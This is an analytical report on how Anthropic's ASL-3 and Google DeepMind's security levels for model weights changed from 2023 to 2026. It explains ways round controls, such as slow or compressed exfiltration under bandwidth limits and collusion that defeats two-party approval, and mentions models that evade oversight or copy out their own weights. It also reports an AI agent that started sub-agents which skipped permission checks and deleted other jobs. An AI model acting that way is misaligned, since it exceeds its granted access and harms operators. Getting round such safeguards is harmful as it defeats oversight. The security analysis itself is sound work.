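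The new footnote also affects Anthropic's October 2024 plan to replace permanent access to weights with temporary access on request. The people who make those requests count as sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could still meet the ASL-3 Security Standard if a dishonest engineer defeated the approval system.

### Five attackers under three versions

The table applies the wording of each version to five examples.

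| Attacker | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 2.2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransomware gang | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| A state's untargeted campaign | In scope, but only to make theft expensive | In scope | In scope |
| A state's targeted attack | In scope, but only to make theft expensive | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| An engineer who can request access to weights | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |
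| An employee recruited by a state | Unclear | Unclear | Out of scope |

Some of these entries require interpretation. Version 1.0 did not name employees in its definition of non-state attackers, but it committed Anthropic to a programme against insider threats and to testing for them, so the engineer was in scope. It is less clear whether the recruited employee was. Bribing one engineer might be cheap, so the promise that states could not steal the weights without "significant expense" might have covered this case. But Anthropic's early sketch of ASL-4 included defences against states that had employees' help, which suggests that it did not expect ASL-3 to stop them.

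Version 2.0 was inconsistent about which state-compromised insiders it excluded. In the main text, Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it through "insider compromise", which seems to cover any employee recruited for the purpose. In a footnote, it excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. When Anthropic described the change in version 2.2, it cited only the old footnote, although the old main text had already excluded most such cases. The exclusion of state-compromised insiders in version 2.2 was therefore partly a clarification, but the exclusion of insiders who have access and no connection to a state was new.

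### Why Anthropic excluded insiders

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of version 2.2. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it was concerned that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

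The ASL-3 Security Standard also applies at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. At this threshold, Anthropic was mainly concerned that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which does not require stealing weights.

The argument that jailbreaks are more likely than theft has some force. Anyone can copy a jailbreak from a website and use it within minutes, while few people have the hardware to run a stolen model. An employee who steals a model for money would also be more likely to sell it to one buyer than to publish it. But theft could still be likely, and it could do more damage even if it happened less often, because Anthropic can patch a jailbreak but can't recall a stolen file.

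The same argument would justify excluding criminal hackers, because a theft by them is no more likely than a theft by an engineer to give large numbers of people access. Anthropic kept criminals in scope, so it must have had another reason to exclude insiders. The most obvious explanation is that people whose jobs require access are much harder to stop, and the necessary controls slow down everyone's research. That might be a good reason, but Anthropic did not give it in the changelog. Nor did it explain why weapons misuse after a theft, which it had called a significant risk of catastrophe in 2023, now mattered less.

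Anthropic's reasoning about AI research is harder to reconcile with the rest of the policy. Version 2.2 still requires the ASL-3 Security Standard, which deals entirely with theft, at AI R&D-4. The requirement does little if theft is not the main threat at this threshold, but if theft does matter, an engineer with access is one of the most obvious thieves. In October 2024, Anthropic expected its AI research threshold to require protection even against theft by states. By May 2025, it had split that threshold in two and kept this requirement only for the upper part.

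### The objections of May 2025

On 23 May, the day after Anthropic activated ASL-3, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised the company in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* for "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (Greenblatt, 2025). He welcomed the new protections, and he credited Anthropic for its public record of revisions, which included an explanation of this change. But he doubted that the change was minor and objected to its timing.

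He guessed that "systems that process model weights" might include any way of working with the weights except through a restricted interface the company was very confident was secure. On that reading, a high fraction of technical employees could count as sophisticated insiders.

The exclusion might also weaken protection against attackers who remained in scope. Outside hackers often break into an employee's computer or account and use that person's access. If Anthropic's defences cannot stop a dishonest engineer, they may not stop a ransomware gang that has taken over an engineer's account. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised crime without meeting the old standard for insiders. This is probably his strongest point, because it does not depend on how likely employees are to steal. Some defences, such as hardware keys, can stop a remote hacker but not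 an insider, though the difference becomes small once the hacker controls an engineer's computer during an approved session.

The change also weakened oversight within the company. One of the easiest ways for employees to judge their company's security is to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves. Under version 2.2, an engineer who concluded that they could would not have found a breach of the policy.

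Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that weight security was not very important at Anthropic's threshold for weapons. But he argued that people might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread widely and become more dangerous as techniques for drawing out its abilities improved. On AI research, he argued that a thief who was hostile or less careful than Anthropic could use a stolen model to speed up their own AI development.

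ASL-3 security also has to be good enough for every model between its own threshold and the next one. Under version 2.2, the next threshold for AI research is AI R&D-5, at which one year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. A model just below that level would be far more valuable to a rival than one that had just reached AI R&D-4, but Anthropic could protect both to the same standard. Greenblatt thought AI R&D-4 should already require ASL-4 security.

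#### Was Anthropic complying before the change?

The timing also made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic might have been breaking its policy until 14 May. The policy required ASL-3 security, or interim measures of equal strength, as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If the company's controls already met the old standard, it had no obvious reason to lower the standard a week before release, so perhaps the controls met only the new one.

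Greenblatt also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. A late review might have found a weakness, and the company might have covered it with temporary measures until it changed the policy. Anthropic might even have decided only after 14 May that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, although that would have left at most eight days before the release.

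In its changelog, Anthropic explains why insiders matter less at ASL-3 but not why it changed the rule that week, and the other public documents do not settle the question. The company had begun work on the ASL-3 controls in advance because it expected that a model might soon need them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), so it had not been caught unprepared by a sudden test result. The early start makes the late change more surprising, but the preparations may also have shown the company how hard the original standard was to meet. A separate complaint from that month, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, concerned the company's promises about ASL-4.

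### Do insiders include people at other companies?

Anthropic employees discussed the footnote publicly after Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised another problem in November 2025. Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, some of which compete with it in AI. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) pointed out that the weights are at most as secure as those companies' data centres. Version 2.2 still promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that if executives at a cloud company supported a theft, the company's espionage team could get physical access to the machines, and Anthropic probably couldn't stop it. He believed Anthropic had promised to withstand such a theft, though he did not think one likely.

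Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, replied that the update of 14 May addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee elaborated under the post, reading "insiders" as including people at partner companies with authorised access, so that the footnote excluded them just as it excluded Anthropic's own engineers. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Anthropic's reading could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought most of the people covered worked at Anthropic.

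The size of the group matters because Anthropic's case rests partly on it being small. As an illustration, if each member independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 1 per cent with 100 people and about 22 per cent with 2,500.

The policy's text supports Habryka's view that the people who control a partner's environment are not all exempt. Versions 2.0 and 2.2 both require Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard in that environment, which would be odd if those people were all exempt. His conclusion that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy is less certain, because it also depends on how well the cloud companies' hardware protects against their own staff. Another commenter cited an independent review of Amazon's system that found no way for Amazon's employees to read customers' data.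 Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections.

The exchange also showed that the footnote was unclear within Anthropic. The employee had assumed that sophisticated insiders were people with authorised access to the *weights* and, even after asking colleagues, did not know why Anthropic had written "systems that process model weights". The two phrases cover different people, because technicians may be able to access those systems without permission to access the weights. The employee also said that the main worry at this level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that keeping out most opportunistic attackers would be enough. This standard is close to Anthropic's description of ASL-2.

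The employee offered to push for clearer wording in the next version. That version, 3.0, was a complete rewrite published in February 2026. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe fixed security requirements for each capability level as a feature of the old policy.

### What rose and what fell

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic made the procedures around ASL-3 stricter, which made the standard harder to ignore but did not make the weights more secure. Under version 1.0, Anthropic was to consider deleting the weights if a model unexpectedly passed the threshold during training. From version 2.0 onwards, it promised to delete them if it could not protect them adequately by other means. It also promised to write a report on how it met the standard, renew its approval at least once a year, notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2, and commission an outside review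 about once a year. That review would check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, not whether its security worked.

In May 2025, Anthropic also raised the security it required for its most capable model from ASL-2 to ASL-3. ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers, and ASL-3 security had to stop organised criminals as well.

ASL-3 in May 2025 was a weaker standard than Anthropic had described in September 2023. The defences no longer had to make targeted theft by a state expensive or stop an engineer with access. Because it left out those insiders, the final version also fell short of RAND's SL3. Anthropic argued that each excluded group of attackers added little to the risk at this level. These attackers were among the hardest to stop, so the changes would also make sense if Anthropic was adjusting the standard to what it could achieve in time.

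## What did Anthropic put in place when it activated ASL-3?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards without having established that the model needed them. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold, CBRN-3, to stay under ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare stronger protections for its next most capable model and apply them whether or not tests showed they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start finding and fixing their faults early.

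Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some of the outside specialists who tested it found it qualitatively different from any earlier model they had tried. Anthropic still could not determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because determining this takes longer as models approach the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and stayed under ASL-2.

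Anthropic described the decision as erring on the side of caution and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. That fairly describes the evidence but suggests Anthropic had more choice than it did. Once Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, its own policy allowed it to release Opus 4 only with the ASL-3 safeguards or interim measures of equal strength.

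Anthropic has kept its best models under ASL-3 since then. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 required ASL-3 protections, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

### The thefts Anthropic planned for

The activation report of May 2025 uses the list of attackers from version 2.2, which leaves out states that target the company. The ASL-3 Security Standard protects the model weights because Anthropic believes that building a weapon with a model's help would take long, repeated exchanges, and someone who stole the weights could have these on other computers without interruption. Anthropic's wider security programme also covers customer data and other intellectual property, but the standard does not depend on how well the programme protects them.

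Anthropic considered six things an attacker might do. Four are ways to get in: compromising an employee's laptop or phone, tampering with a supplier's software or services, breaking into an office or coercing an employee, and attacking servers and cloud services. The fifth is extending limited access until it reaches the weights, and the sixth is copying the weights out. A criminal gang might, for example, trick an engineer into installing malware, use the engineer's laptop to gain further permissions, and then send the weights to its own server. Anthropic can stop the theft at any of these steps, so it does not need every control to work every time.

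Anthropic developed this analysis internally, asked outside partners to check it for gaps and ran simulated attacks to find controls it had missed. Its examples don't include bribery, although RAND thought bribery likely to work for a criminal syndicate. They do include coercion, but that fits poorly with version 2.2, because Anthropic had just excluded sophisticated insiders, and an engineer who can request access to the weights counts as one even when threatened by a gang.

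### Two people for every request

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls, and it described four of them in some detail. The total is a poor measure of how secure the weights are, because a single control can be anything from an automatic logout to a system that governs all access to the weights.

Two-party authorisation is the control closest to the weights. As planned in October 2024, an employee needs a second person's approval for each access request and gets only temporary access. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot reach the weights with that account alone, and Anthropic's security team has a short list of requests to monitor.

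The approval rule does not stop two dishonest employees who approve each other's requests, or a hacker who takes over an engineer's computer during an approved session. It also does little if people approve colleagues' requests out of habit. The servers that answer customers have to load the weights without someone approving it each time, so a hacker who takes over one of them may not need an employee's permission.

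### A limit on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, a measure called egress bandwidth control. Anthropic considers this control more experimental than the rest. RAND includes a hardware version of it in SL4.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a 2-terabyte model and a thief who copies it at the full permitted speed. Anthropic has not published its limits, and says only that its weights take up multiple terabytes.

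| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |

The limit gives the security team time to block the traffic, though it does not prevent theft by itself. If the team needs three days to notice and respond, the limit has to be below about 7.7 megabytes per second for a file of this size. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief who started in the evening could finish before the staff returned the next morning.

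A patient thief can avoid detection by sending data slowly enough that the traffic looks normal. At a tenth of a megabyte per second, the copy would take about 231 days. That is a long time in this industry, but the stolen model would still be dangerous, and if nobody noticed the leak, the limit would only have delayed the theft. To catch such a leak, a company has to track how much data goes to each destination over months, as well as look for sudden peaks.

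A thief can also get around the limit faster by storing each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file before it is sent. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would cut the illustrative model to 500 gigabytes, which takes about six days to send at 1 megabyte per second, with some loss of quality. If the limit applies separately to each connection, using ten connections is ten times as fast. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive or taking another copy of the weights from a place that has no such limit.

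Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" in May 2025. It expected the limits to eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Work on the controls had already forced the company to learn how data left its systems, which had improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, which it thought might become necessary. By February 2026 it had dropped the word "preliminary", but it claimed only that the limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect.

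### Laptops and code

Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on employees' devices, a control called binary allowlisting, and combines this with software that looks for signs of an attack on each device. Malware in an email attachment should fail to start even if an employee opens it. Anthropic claimed only that the combination blocks "less sophisticated malware". An attacker does not need to install anything if they exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as a web browser, or persuade an employee to give away a login.

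Anthropic also tightened the process for changing the code around its weights and security systems. Developers must sign their changes cryptographically, some changes need extra reviews, and specific teams are responsible for the most critical parts. This makes it harder for an attacker to slip in code that disables a protection. But a signature proves only whose key was used, and reviewers can miss a well-disguised flaw. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That saves time, but an attacker who learned what Claude tends to overlook could exploit those blind spots.

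### Alarms, staff and audits

The remaining measures are mostly ordinary good practice, as Anthropic acknowledges. It collects security logs in one place, analyses them automatically and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. It also sets up decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any access to one strongly suggests an intruder. These measures can stop a theft only if someone responds before the copy is complete, so the alarms and the bandwidth limit depend on each other.

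In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. That was just inside the range Anthropic expected the ASL-3 standard to require, but below the figure of about 8 per cent a year earlier. The proportion therefore seems to have fallen while the company was preparing for ASL-3, although the two figures may not count the same jobs. The number of security staff may still have grown, since Anthropic was hiring quickly.

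Anthropic provided less evidence about audits. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required only plans for audits, though Anthropic expected these to include checking whether a sample of the controls worked in practice. By the time of activation, outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic did not publish their findings, or say that an outside auditor had checked the finished controls in operation. It cited several security certifications, some of which involved audits, but these cover information security in general rather than the theft of weights. It also hires specialists to attack its systems but does not publish the results.

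The activation report's list of unfinished work may be its most informative part. The list begins with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception might be an old system that does not yet meet a new rule, or a team that needs more freedom for a few weeks. Every large company has exceptions, but a thief will look for them, and Anthropic did not say how many there were or whether any were close to the weights.

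#### Weights on other companies' computers

Anthropic also requires its cloud partners to have equivalent protections, including approval before anyone gets access, code review by more than one person, logs, test attacks, and defences against the partner's own insiders. When Habryka questioned this arrangement, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers.

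Anthropic has to take much of its data-centre partners' security on trust. Habryka thought it unlikely that the company had cameras in its partners' data centres, or access logs that the partners could not alter. He guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would think it worth trying to steal the weights within a year. Anthropic has not published evidence on how it checks its partners' controls.

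### Did Anthropic carry out its plans of October 2024?

The activation report does not go through the 17 groups of controls that Anthropic planned in October 2024, so readers have to compare the report with that plan themselves.

| Planned in October 2024 | Reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Temporary access to weights, with another employee's approval | In place |
| Only approved software on every device | In place on Anthropic's devices, with no figure for coverage |
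| Scanning of outside software for known flaws | In place |
| Centralised logs and monitoring of access to weights | In place |
| Decoys, including fake weights | Decoys in place, no mention of fake weights |
| Searches of offices for intruders and surveillance devices | Office security and monitoring in place, no mention of searches |
| Research tools that give no direct access to weights | No mention |
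| A structured insider threat programme | No mention |
| A council of executives to oversee security | No mention |
| No mention | Preliminary limits on outgoing data |

Anthropic put in place the protections that matter most against an outside attack. It also added a bandwidth limit, which it presented as its most distinctive control, though this was not on its list of planned measures.

The gaps are harder to interpret, because Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was leaving out some controls, and in October 2024 that many of those on the list were already in place. It may well have an insider threat programme, since even ASL-2 requires one. But two of the three unmentioned plans would have done the most to restrain employees, the group whose coverage Anthropic had reduced eight days earlier. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated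 insiders, but gave no date or target.

### What Anthropic has published since

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, so the next approval was due by about May 2026. That deadline no longer applied after version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, because Anthropic stated in that month's Risk Report that the new version governed all its models, regardless of release date. Anthropic's list of policy updates up to 26 May 2026 includes neither a re-approval nor any results from the yearly outside review of procedures that version 2.2 had promised. Anthropic may have done both without publishing them.

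Anthropic's Risk Reports are now the main public source on the security of its weights, as its system cards mainly cover each model's capabilities and behaviour. In the February report, Anthropic described ten "notable" controls, including two-party authorisation, the bandwidth limit and software allowlisting. It also gave some details missing from the activation report. For instance, staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and valid credentials, if stolen, do not work on sensitive systems from outside approved network locations. Anthropic described these controls as current practice, not as requirements, and said it had found its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid".

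In the same report, Anthropic gives a more candid reason for leaving out states and sophisticated insiders, which is that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In version 2.2, it had excluded states on the grounds that they should not gain much from the model. The newer explanation supports the suspicion that feasibility was part of the reason all along, although Anthropic did not say so about 2025.

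Anthropic published a second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report lists the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. This time Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not show which six they apply to. The redaction is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the caveats matter.

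Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are growing faster than its defences. As Anthropic blocks other ways of exploiting Claude, such as distillation, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive.

#### Incidents

No theft of Claude's weights is publicly known. That is weak evidence that the controls work, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace and a company might not disclose a theft.

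The incidents Anthropic has disclosed mostly concern other systems, but they show how its protections can fail. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. They could use that model for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes and that nobody had accessed any weights. In two weeks, a thief limited to 1 megabyte per second could copy about 1.2 terabytes, more than half of the illustrative model. Anthropic presumably watches its weights far more closely than a vendor's platform, so it might notice a theft much sooner, but it has published no figure for how quickly it would.

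A longer failure affected the ASL-3 protections against misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. This has no direct bearing on weight security, but it shows that Anthropic can miss a large gap for eleven months in a control it has announced and believes is running.

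In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Automated monitoring covered none of these agents, so Anthropic learned of them only through the damage, which an agent quietly copying files would not have caused. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring of AI agents still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

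#### Independent review

Anthropic has published no independent assessment of whether its ASL-3 security would stop the attackers it names. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 commits the company only to "work towards" making public reviews a regular practice.

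The closest thing to such a test was of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat that system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In an equivalent test for the weights, an outside team would use an ordinary employee's laptop and account to try to copy out a decoy file of several terabytes, then report how far it got before anyone noticed.

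## How did Google DeepMind's security levels change?

Google DeepMind published its first framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, on 17 May 2024, 13 days before RAND's final report. The framework describes the company's own scale of five levels of protection for model weights and roughly compares four of them with the levels in RAND's interim report. The company did not yet say which models needed which level.

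### The scale of May 2024

| Google's level | Main measures | Rough RAND equivalent, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Ordinary company security, such as a second proof of identity at login, basic access controls and test attacks | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, which stay separate from models in use; records of each model's origin that nobody can forge | 3 |
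| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, unless the business needs it | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | People who can reach the weights alone must use hardened workstations that resist tampering and log more of what they do | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, even together; confidential computing on dedicated hardware | 5 |

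Each step mainly reduces how many people can reach the weights and how much they can do alone. At Level 2, members of the core research team could still reach the weights without a colleague's approval, although they would be among the people best placed to steal them. The scale does not include guarded buildings, staff vetting or defences against bribery, which make up much of RAND's higher levels.

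Google's conversions also look generous compared with RAND's final report, though the interim version may have differed. Google equated its Level 1 with RAND's SL3, which in the final report also includes an insider threat programme and searches for hidden devices. The main technical measure at Google's Level 4 is confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, not SL5.

Version 1.0 has seven capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels, covering autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The security scale described protective measures, but Google did not tie any threshold to a security level, so no model had to have them. Google said it would match thresholds to security levels in later plans, and aimed to have the framework working by early 2025.

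### RAND's levels replace Google's own

Google DeepMind (2025) adopted RAND's security levels in version 2.0 of its framework, on 4 February 2025, and recommended one for each of its misuse thresholds. It recommended SL2, which covers lone professional hackers, for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3, which adds criminal syndicates and insiders, for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4, which covers ordinary state operations, for models that automate it completely. It also added two thresholds for models that might deceive the people overseeing them, but gave these no security level.

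Google adopted RAND's goals without its benchmarks, which is a legitimate use of the report. But Google also dropped its own table of measures, so readers of version 2.0 could see which level Google thought a model should have but had less information for checking whether Google had reached it.

Google DeepMind explained its reasons in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, and in the framework itself. Strong security can limit access and slow innovation, so the company wanted to reserve the strongest for the greatest risks. It gave AI research the highest security level because anyone who stole a model that could speed up AI development might use it to build more powerful models, including ones with all the other dangerous capabilities.

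For weapons, Google accepted that a leak could be "highly damaging" but argued that the model would most help low-resourced actors, who were unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument, like Anthropic's for leaving out states, depends on the thief also being the eventual user. A criminal group that can defeat SL2 might sell the model, or publish it after failing to collect a ransom.

Google argued that a stolen model could help criminals carry out cyberattacks on a large scale, but that defenders would also have capable models, so it considered the net harm of a theft "relatively ambiguous". This argument is more convincing for organisations that fix software flaws within days than for those that run old software and rarely update it.

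In its announcement, Google said version 2.0 set out "stronger security protocols". That is accurate for the two AI research thresholds. For weapons and cyberattacks, however, Google recommended a level below Level 1 of its 2024 scale, the first level above the status quo, because it had equated Level 1 with RAND's third level. This was not strictly a cut, since version 1.0 had not assigned a level to models that reached those thresholds.

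### New thresholds, same levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (22 September 2025) keeps the same security levels but changes the capabilities that trigger them. Google added a threshold for models that can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It recommended SL2 for this threshold, arguing that such harm develops slowly and that society can defend itself in other ways.

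Google removed the threshold for models that make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper, for example by fully automating them. It now recommended a security level for such a model only if the model also met the threshold for high-impact attacks, which requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". Flynn and colleagues explained that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment.

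In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold for accelerating AI research if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast as between 2020 and 2024. Google deleted "can" and the example in version 3.0, so a model now reaches the threshold only once it has accelerated progress, and someone could steal it before then. Google also sets earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model is getting close, which may lead it to strengthen security sooner, but its recommendation of SL3 applies to models that have reached the threshold itself.

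Google DeepMind also added a reason for not going above SL3 here. It expected the acceleration to come from models built into a company's way of working, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. That may well be true for a criminal gang, but a rival AI company already has researchers, computing power and similar tools, so it could make much better use of the weights.

For weapons, Google widened the group that the model might help from "low-resourced" to "low to medium resourced" actors but still recommended SL2. It now argued that these actors were unlikely to threaten the weights as seriously as RAND's OC3 attackers, such as well-known criminal groups. This claim is more cautious than the one it replaced, because a group can fall short of OC3 and still be capable of theft.

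### Security Level 2+

In April 2026, Google raised its security recommendations for the first time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) replaces SL2 with "Security Level 2+" for all three misuse thresholds (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation). The new level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures "designed to address risks from insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors".

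According to Google, these measures may include:

- a team dedicated to insider risk;
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- isolated environments for processing material from untrusted sources;
- test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries;
- an active search for intruders, with a response team available at all hours.

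The item on training data reflects a wider change in Google's security goals, which now include preventing unauthorised modification of the weights as well as theft. An intruder who alters a model without copying anything could, for example, make it insert flaws into the code it writes. RAND's levels do not cover tampering, so in this respect Google went beyond the scale it had adopted.

RAND has no SL2+. It defines SL3 by the attackers involved, insiders and well-resourced criminals, yet Google ranks its new level below SL3. The two levels seem to differ in their security measures. In a footnote, Google says its SL3 may add controls "designed to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure, and prevent data exfiltration". A company could therefore follow the examples for SL2+ and still let one employee reach the weights alone, though the insider risk team might catch a dishonest one.

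It is also unclear how much new work the higher level involves. Google lists background checks among the additions, but elsewhere in the same document it counts them among its existing "baseline controls". That passage is about employees misusing a model rather than stealing one, and Google concludes there that it needs no further measures. If everyone with sensitive access already undergoes these checks, Google was already doing part of what the higher level adds.

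Google DeepMind barely changed its explanations when it set the new levels. For weapons, it still argues that the people who would benefit most are unlikely to be OC3-grade thieves. That supports stopping at SL2, and Google does not explain why it went further. For cyberattacks, it still says that well-resourced states might want the model but that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

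Google did little to publicise the increase. In its April 2026 update to Flynn and colleagues' announcement, Google described only the other main change, two lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. These cover harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One concerns weapons and the other models that might evade human oversight. Neither has a named security level, and Google only has to judge that its security for these models is "adequate".

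### Every threshold and its security level

The table groups thresholds that address broadly the same danger, even where Google renamed or redefined them. "None" means the threshold existed but had no security level, and a dash means that version of the framework had no such threshold.

| Capability | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (Feb 2025) | 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
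| Helping amateurs or modestly resourced groups build weapons (biological only in 1.0) | None | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ | Rise |
| Helping experts develop new biological threats | None | — | — | — | Gap: dropped without ever having a level |
| Helping build weapons that cause significant but not severe harm | — | — | — | None; "adequate" | Gap |
| Automating attacks on poorly defended organisations | None | SL2 | — | — | Fall: threshold removed |
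| Helping with severe cyberattacks | None | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ | Rise |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | — | — | SL2 | SL2+ | Rise |
| Accelerating AI research | None | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 | Same level, later trigger since 3.0 |
| Automating AI research | None | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | Same level |
| Acquiring resources and running copies of itself | None | — | — | — | Gap: dropped without ever having a level |
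| Evading basic oversight | — | None | None | None; "adequate" | Gap |
| Evading oversight even when people monitor its reasoning | — | None | None | — | Gap: dropped without ever having a level |

The gaps for models that evade oversight may matter less than they seem to, because the main concern is what such a model does inside Google, and Google proposes to monitor its reasoning. Still, a model that can evade oversight might copy its own weights out. Google DeepMind notes in its section on AI research that weight security also protects against a model "exfiltrating itself", but it recommends a specific level only for models that accelerate or automate AI research.

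### "Recommend" and "adequate"

Version 1.0 of Google's framework described only security measures that "may be applied", but in versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 Google began to "recommend" security levels. It describes each recommendation as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", so the levels read more like advice to the whole industry than rules for Google. Google says its own security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels but does not state which level its systems have reached.

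Google's firmest wording is in the criteria for accepting a risk that it introduced in version 3.0. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google will deem the risk acceptable for further development or deployment if the weights have the recommended level of security, if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google therefore has to make an assessment, but it doesn't have to apply the recommended level.

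One ground for calling security adequate is that it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Suppose two companies each have a model that accelerates AI research, and both protect it at SL2. Each could cite the other's security to justify its own, and both could stay below the SL3 that Google recommends. Version 3.1 makes clear that Google can meet this standard with "mitigations already in place".

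Google also loosened the conditions for lowering a recommendation. Under version 2.0, it might lower one if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it might do so if comparable public models have weaker security. This exception makes sense when the comparable models are open-weight, because guarding a model achieves little if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. It makes less sense when the public can use the comparable models only through a company's service, because a thief would still have to steal their weights.

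The framework has become less clear about who makes these judgements. Version 2.0 names three internal councils that might approve the response when a model comes close to a threshold. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function" and similar bodies. A member of the research organisation GovAI criticised this in a personal review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, pointing out that Google does not say who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree. The reviewer also thought the framework still relied on internal judgement with too little outside accountability.

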